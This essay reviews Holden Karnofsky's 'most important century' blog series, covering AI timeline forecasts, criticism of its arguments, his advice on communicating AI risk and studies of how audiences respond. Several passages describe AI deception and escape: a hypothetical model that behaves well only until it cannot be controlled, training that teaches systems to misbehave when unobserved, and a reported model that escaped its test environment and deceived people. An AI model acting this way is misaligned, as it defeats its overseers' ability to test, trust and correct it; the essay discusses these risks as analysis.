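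Forecasters disagree about how far away the rest is. In November, Patel (2026) hosted two of them in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research through automation is weak evidence that AI will soon outdo experts at everything, because progress in other fields may wait on things like collecting data. Even so, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a long post about people who had just moved their dates closer.

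Even Erdil, the more cautious of Patel's two guests, has a shorter timeline than Karnofsky did. According to Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Karnofsky gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Erdil's milestone also sounds harder to reach, since it means automating everything and not only science. In the Astral Codex Ten review of biological anchors, Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s and attributed later dates to people who expect today's methods to fail.

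Recent forecasts have also mostly predicted AI progress later than it came. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored them against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had expected too little, and that superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had expected even less. He included himself among those who had underestimated it.

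None of Karnofsky's three dates has arrived, so it is too early to judge his forecasts. His forecast of "more than 10% by 2036" will be hard to fault whatever happens. The 2060 figure is probably no longer useful for planning, but the claim that AI could transform the world within this century looks considerably safer than it did in 2021. Karnofsky still thinks the stakes are high. In an interview with Robert Wiblin after joining Anthropic, he called AI "maybe humanity's most important event ever".

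### "Wild" and "wacky"

In April 2023 Spencer Becker-Kahn published *The 'Wild' and 'Wacky' Claims of Karnofsky's 'Most Important Century'* on the Effective Altruism Forum. His criticism would apply even if all of Karnofsky's dates had been right. He had read drafts of some of the posts as a new researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was taken aback that clever people around him accepted such an unusual worldview on such informal arguments.

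Becker-Kahn's main complaint is that Karnofsky never provides a way to measure a century's importance, so nobody can compare two centuries, and a critic can't explain precisely why the argument fails. It is also unclear what "could" means in "could be the most important century". The series later gives a probability of 15–30%, but for the claim being true "in one sense or another". Becker-Kahn thinks this vagueness makes the series more persuasive, because many people will agree with a loose claim even if they would reject most of the exact claims it might stand for.

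Becker-Kahn also thinks the claim shifts. Karnofsky wrote that even if he was wrong about the "most important century," he would still think the series' general idea was importantly right. Becker-Kahn thought this came close to excusing Karnofsky from ever having to show that this is the most important century.

Karnofsky tried to define "most important century" in a supplementary post. He thinks there is a good chance that humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events this century, which makes this our last chance to shape how that happens, and that whatever replaces us will build stable civilizations across the galaxy for billions of years. Becker-Kahn replied that this confuses what the phrase means with the reasons for believing it. He has a point, but Karnofsky's summary does contain a usable test. If humans can hand over control of the world only once, we can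 single out the century in which they do it without needing a scale of importance. Karnofsky should have said so plainly at the start.

The series is weaker on how unlikely it is to begin with that this century is the most important. Karnofsky acknowledged that if civilization lasts billions of years, a century picked at random has less than one chance in 10 million of being the most important. One commenter on the critique calculated that raising that probability to about one in five would take evidence 2.5 million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Karnofsky answered that this is plainly not an average century. Becker-Kahn objected that living in strange times doesn't make every strange claim more likely.

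The growth calculation could help here. If the most important century must be one of the fast-growing ones, the starting odds improve from one in 10 million to about one in 80, even without considering AI. But Karnofsky would have to show that importance goes with fast growth, and he mostly left readers to assume it. Another Forum reader pointed out that he also tended to conflate "transformative AI is coming this century" with "this is the most important century". An AI revolution as big as the industrial one could still be followed by several others, any of which might matter more.

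Becker-Kahn also criticizes the style. Karnofsky often calls his own thesis wild or wacky, which Becker-Kahn compares to opening with "what I'm about to say might sound crazy, but...". The objection is that this disarms skeptics in advance and makes believing the thesis feel more exciting than doubting it. That effect is hard to prove, and Karnofsky had an honest reason for the habit, since the thesis's wildness had kept him skeptical for years. Either way, calling the thesis wild does nothing to support it.

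Commenters defended Karnofsky on two points. Becker-Kahn had mocked him for treating a galactic civilization 100,000 years from now as much the same as one this century. A commenter explained that Karnofsky was answering people who reject his view because it implies we live in too special a time, but that objection also applies to the slower, 100,000-year view. Karnofsky had also said outright that the slower view is less urgent for people alive now.

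The other dispute was over Karnofsky's claim to examine strange possibilities with "as much rigor as possible", which Becker-Kahn had criticized. A commenter noted that, in context, Karnofsky was describing a mindset he had developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, not describing the rigor of his blog posts. A reader who had repeated the criticism withdrew it. Becker-Kahn largely stood by his reading. He thought Karnofsky wanted both credit for long, rigorous thought and the leniency people give blog posts.

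### Drafts and rigor

Karnofsky used the time to get feedback. He thanks his sister, his wife and Elie Hassenfeld for reading the earliest and least readable drafts, and ten "beta readers", among others, for telling him what did and didn't make sense. This is a good way to make difficult material understandable, and the series is much easier to follow than the reports behind it. Such feedback is less likely to reveal a missing definition, because readers who feel they get the general idea have no reason to complain.

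He was also unusually willing to publish the weaknesses in his argument. Two of the supplementary posts have "weak point" in the title. In one, he acknowledges that he should have said more about how complete automation has to be before the explosion follows. In the other, he acknowledges the same about how AI could lock in the long-run future. Both steps are central to the argument, so he deserves credit for pointing out the gaps, but he did so in appendices after building the series on those steps.

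Becker-Kahn's essay appeared 21 months after the first post, although he had seen drafts. He suggested that such criticism is rare because a critic has to make a vague argument precise before attacking it properly, and many people who find the argument unconvincing don't think that is worth the trouble. Karnofsky had written that he hoped for more chances to "be criticized and change my mind", and defining "most important" in the opening post would have given him more.

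## Seeking understanding instead of attention

By early 2023, Karnofsky seemed more worried about people accepting half of his argument than about people rejecting it. That January, in the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he asked anyone with an audience, however small, to help explain the risks of AI. But he was not excited about "blasting around hyper-simplified messages". He wanted people to understand the problem well enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth, rather than just nod along to "AI safety is important".

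This high bar shaped his advice on method. He preferred sustained, repeated contact with friends or subscribers over "viral blasts", unless a writer was good enough to get subtle ideas across that way. Readers had often told him that concrete examples helped, so he recommended simple analogies, chosen carefully to keep the important part.

### The friend who joins the race

Karnofsky explained the danger with a story. You want a friend to care about AI risk, so you need to convince them that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes and that building it in a hurry could be dangerous. Your friend won't care about the second point without believing the first, so you start with the first. Unfortunately, it is also easier to understand. Your friend accepts it, decides that the people or countries they like should build powerful AI first, and starts helping them before you have explained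 why haste is dangerous.

He said he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples, so readers have to take his word for it. He was especially worried about people in and around governments. He thought they were preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten every country.

Adding that AI is dangerous doesn't necessarily help. Dangerous things sound powerful, so a vague warning can make AI more attractive to someone who wants power. It can also leave people too easily reassured. Karnofsky imagined that AI systems would cause some alarming incidents, that developers would train them to behave better, and that the incidents would become rarer. The public would conclude that the problem was solved, but the training would have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody could catch or stop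 them. To see why they should ask for better evidence, people would need to understand how a system might learn to deceive its testers, not just that AI is dangerous.

He therefore wanted communicators to explain how AI could turn against the people who built it, because this danger makes winning a race look much less appealing. He also wanted the public to expect AI companies to show that a powerful system is safe before deploying it.

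Karnofsky disagreed that warnings about AI had already done more harm than good by attracting investment. He granted that without the warnings the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he thought almost nobody would then be aware of the risks or working on them, which seemed worse to him.

### Caution and competition

The friend in the story has chosen what Karnofsky calls the competition frame over the caution frame. He had described both in the September 2021 Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the competition frame, the main question is who develops transformative AI first, because that government or company could end up making many of the crucial decisions. The caution frame is mainly about how people develop it, because a rushed or reckless process could leave everyone worse off, whoever wins.

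Misaligned AI is the worst outcome in the caution frame. In the next worst, rival countries or coalitions that already have extremely advanced technology race to expand through space or go to war. It would be better if they negotiated before reaching that point, and best if they coordinated well enough to delay irreversible steps while people worked out what future they wanted.

The two frames often lead to opposite advice. Someone focused on competition may want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or at a company with wise leaders. Someone focused on caution may want to discourage investment in AI and build trust between major powers. Karnofsky warned that this division was a simplification, because a cautious person could also favor haste now, for example to give one country a lead large enough to let it slow down later.

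He took both frames seriously and said he was quite uncertain which was more important. The answer depends heavily on how hard it is to align AI, and experts disagreed widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents gave less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, while others gave more than a 95% chance.

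Karnofsky feared that the case for competition would win for bad reasons. People get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about avoiding a disaster that nobody intended, and they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. They can also get rich by speeding up an AI project.

Later work makes the pressure to compete easy to believe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices reflected early momentum, their opponents' actions and a fear of falling behind,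 not just a taste for risk.

But Karnofsky's story also assumes that explaining AI's importance pushes people into the race, which neither source tests. Cruz might have wanted to outrace China even if nobody had written about AI risk.

### Waiting for invitations

Karnofsky's own series could have had the effect he feared, because much of it argued that AI could be enormously powerful, and soon. In a footnote to "Spreading messages", he explained how he tried to prevent this. He chose the title "most important century" partly because he expected that time frame to excite the people he worried about less than the people he wanted to draw in. He also raised misaligned AI repeatedly and discussed at length why people might overrate competition.

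Karnofsky ended the series with *Call to Vigilance*, a piece against hasty action. He argued that people who hear that something could be a billion-dollar company can reasonably cheer and go for it, while people who hear that this could be the most important century should feel somewhat sick and sit down to think.

Finally, he stuck to passive promotion, accepting invitations to discuss his work but not seeking them out. He figured that people interested enough to approach him would be more likely to treat the ideas in depth and less likely to oversimplify them. He didn't claim to have gotten all the tradeoffs right.

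One of these precautions worked less well for the blog's first readers than the footnote suggests. Karnofsky wrote that he had raised misaligned AI in two pieces, including a guest post devoted to it, before discussing how soon transformative AI might arrive. That is the reading order of the finished series, but the guest post, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021), came out on September 21, six days after the closing piece, when Karnofsky had already published his forecasts. People who followed the blog week by week, probably among its keenest readers, learned when AI might arrive before they got the full explanation of why it could be dangerous.

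Passive promotion also has a limit that better timing wouldn't fix. It selects for interested hosts, but a popular host's audience includes all sorts of people. And the officials Karnofsky worried about most could hear about powerful AI from someone else, without the warnings he had carefully included.

### How people responded

The hosts who invited him gave him plenty of time. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* runs for nearly two hours. Patel asked whether Karnofsky was arguing that we should expect transformative AI because we live in a strange time. Karnofsky said no. His central claim was that AI could transform this century, and he had written about the strangeness of the present only to answer people who found that claim too suspicious to consider. This point is easy to miss in the series, and a short interview might not have reached it. Karnofsky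 also told Patel that he chose the series' title partly because he wanted people to know that he was saying something crazy and should have to defend it.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, interviewed Karnofsky again after a long interview in 2021. This time he discussed what governments, computer security experts, journalists and others could do about AI. His plan included both alignment research and a successful, careful AI lab, so it drew on both of his frames.

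The best-known host was Ezra Klein, who introduced Cold Takes to listeners in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021). The episode, called "How to Do the Most Good", began with charity and left the wilder predictions for the end. Klein warned that it would go to "some very strange places". He had "a lot of trouble believing" the predictions, but thought that considering them could help people see the present more clearly. Karnofsky probably couldn't have hoped for much more from a single interview about such a strange thesis, even with a host who had been interested in effective altruism for years.

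Klein discussed another post that November, in which Karnofsky had sorted worldviews by what people would do with a ship, such as row it faster, steer it somewhere better or lead a mutiny. Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* quotes Klein as wanting more steering in public debate, in the form of more detailed proposals for the far future. He also added a missing category, maintenance, and argued that everyone should have an answer to each question instead of picking a favorite. Karnofsky said he basically agreed with all of this. The exchange was good but had little to do with AI.

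Three days after Klein's interview, the philosopher Peter Singer (2021) discussed Karnofsky's ideas in *The Hinge of History*, a Project Syndicate column that Common Dreams (2021) reprinted. Singer had once written that astronomy shows how insignificant our place in the universe is, but said that a post by Karnofsky had led him to reconsider. He accepted that choices people make now might determine whether life fills the galaxy. But he warned that concern for such a future can trivialize present suffering and justify almost anything, and compared this to how Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism. He recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future.

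In his column, Singer discussed digital minds and settlements on other planets but never mentioned AI. He wrote that Karnofsky drew no ethical conclusions beyond taking the stakes seriously, though by then Karnofsky had finished the series and published a long post on what to do, including alignment research. Singer seems to have been responding mainly to the opening post, on why every view of humanity's future is wild. So a careful and quite sympathetic reader passed the series on to a wide audience without its central argument. Karnofsky had worried about people who would hear that AI was powerful and miss the danger, but Singer mentioned neither its power nor its danger.

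Karnofsky also ran into trouble when he shortened the argument himself. In March 2022, Matthew Barnett criticized an email about transformative AI that Karnofsky had sent to the economist Tyler Cowen. Karnofsky had written that the biological anchors analysis could be run in many ways, but that "they all point to transformative AI this century". Barnett called this misleading, because the analysis assumes that fast progress in hardware and algorithms will continue for decades. Karnofsky stood by nearly all of his points, but admitted that this wording had been unclear and blamed most of the disagreement on the shortened format. Cowen and Barnett were both well informed, so a general audience would presumably have more trouble with a shortened version.

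On the Effective Altruism Forum, members discussed how to reach more people without losing the details. The reader who had asked for videos at the launch hoped that someone as knowledgeable as Karnofsky would lead them, to keep less accurate versions from spreading. A writer for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, was interested in adapting Karnofsky's posts but first wanted to get better at making videos and find a paid editor to check scripts. Other comments were less focused, such as one under the Forum's copy of the 80,000 Hours interview suggesting that recent UFO sightings meant life on another planet had reached the "most important century" first.

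Nobody seems to have published readership figures for Cold Takes, or studied whether it changed people's careers or government policy. *Call to Vigilance* asked interested readers to fill in a form about their skills, so that Karnofsky could find them when suitable opportunities came up. The responses could have provided some evidence, but he doesn't seem to have reported how many people filled it in or whether anyone got a job that way. In June 2024 he added a note recommending a newer census by 80,000 Hours, which he said was more likely to be actively used. The interviews and the column show that the blog reached prominent people, but not what their audiences understood or did afterwards.

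### Eight introductions for machine-learning researchers

Cotra's guest post is a good example of the kind of explanation Karnofsky wanted. She asks readers to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a trillion-dollar company, with no trusted adult to help. You must hire someone to run it, but you can judge candidates only by interviews and work trials. Some are saints who want to help you. Others are sycophants who will do whatever pleases you in the short run, or schemers who will behave well until they have control. An eight-year-old would struggle to tell them apart, and people may have the same problem with an AI system more capable than they are.

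She then connects this to how developers train AI models. Suppose a model that designs drugs does well early on because it learns more chemistry and physics, and so develops a drive to understand them. Later it works out that its developers want useful drugs and would train this drive away if they noticed it. It therefore acts exactly as they hope until they can no longer control it, even though nobody programmed it to deceive them. Cotra also explains why optimists doubt this. One of their reasons is that advanced models may not have long-term goals.

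In December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns reported a pilot study that included this post. They asked 28 researchers, picked at random from authors at major machine-learning conferences, to rate eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's posts on how AI changes as it gets bigger came first overall. Cotra's post came seventh, ahead of only a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI.

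The researchers tended to prefer more technical, less philosophical material written by people in their own field. Some disliked the emphasis on fear or existential risk and asked for empirical evidence. An analogy that helps a newcomer may well seem irrelevant to someone who trains neural networks for a living. This fits Karnofsky's advice to communicators to think about the particular audience they know, but it is also a reason not to expect one set of essays to work for everyone.

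The pilot can't show whether slow writing works better than fast writing. Gates and Burns didn't compare a considered essay with a quick reaction to the news, and the eight items differed in author, length, technical detail and how strongly they argued that AI poses an existential risk. The ranking is also weak evidence about which items persuaded people. A Forum commenter pointed out that some of the popular items were less direct about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because they were less demanding. The same people also read all eight in a set order, which could have affected their ratings.

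### Concern is easier to measure

A few minutes may be enough to raise people's concern about AI. In the pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. Karnofsky's standard is harder to test, since it would require checking whether people could defend their new view against objections.

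Greg Kestin and Nate Soares tried something closer to Karnofsky's approach at a public event at Harvard. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction, then discussed objections with Kestin for about 35 minutes before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%.

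Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But an hour's discussion could make people more confident without making them much better at arguing the point, and the survey didn't test how well they could argue it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction, and answered again immediately afterwards.

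Effects like this may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is about persuasion in general, but its follow-up is one of the better arguments for Karnofsky's preference for repeated contact. In two of its studies, a conversation with a human persuader shifted people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points at first, but by only 0.4 points when researchers asked again months later. Conversations with AI had a larger effect, but it also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9. One good conversation isn't enough, though the researchers didn't test whether several would be.

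Even experts may lack the background for a detailed argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, though people who were already worried may have read more about them. Field concludes that communicators should start by explaining the concepts, much as Karnofsky recommends.

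However, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They therefore recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create public demand for regulation.

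Karnofsky had warned against relying on easy-to-understand risks, since people might lose interest once those seemed under control. Still, voters rarely need to be able to win a detailed argument about a law to support it. His standard makes most sense for people who build AI or write the rules for it, because they will have to judge whether to trust a reassuring result from a safety test. It is less obvious that "practically everyone", as he put it, has to meet it.

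Communicators may be able to use both approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held that July and August, in which participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened. The most successful argument for safety guardrails began with familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, and only then turned to future catastrophes. It appealed to conservative and liberal men and women alike. In 2023 Karnofsky had to use analogies to explain how AI might deceive people, because he thought the systems of the time didn't really do so in the way he feared, but by the summer of 2026 communicators could use an example from the news.
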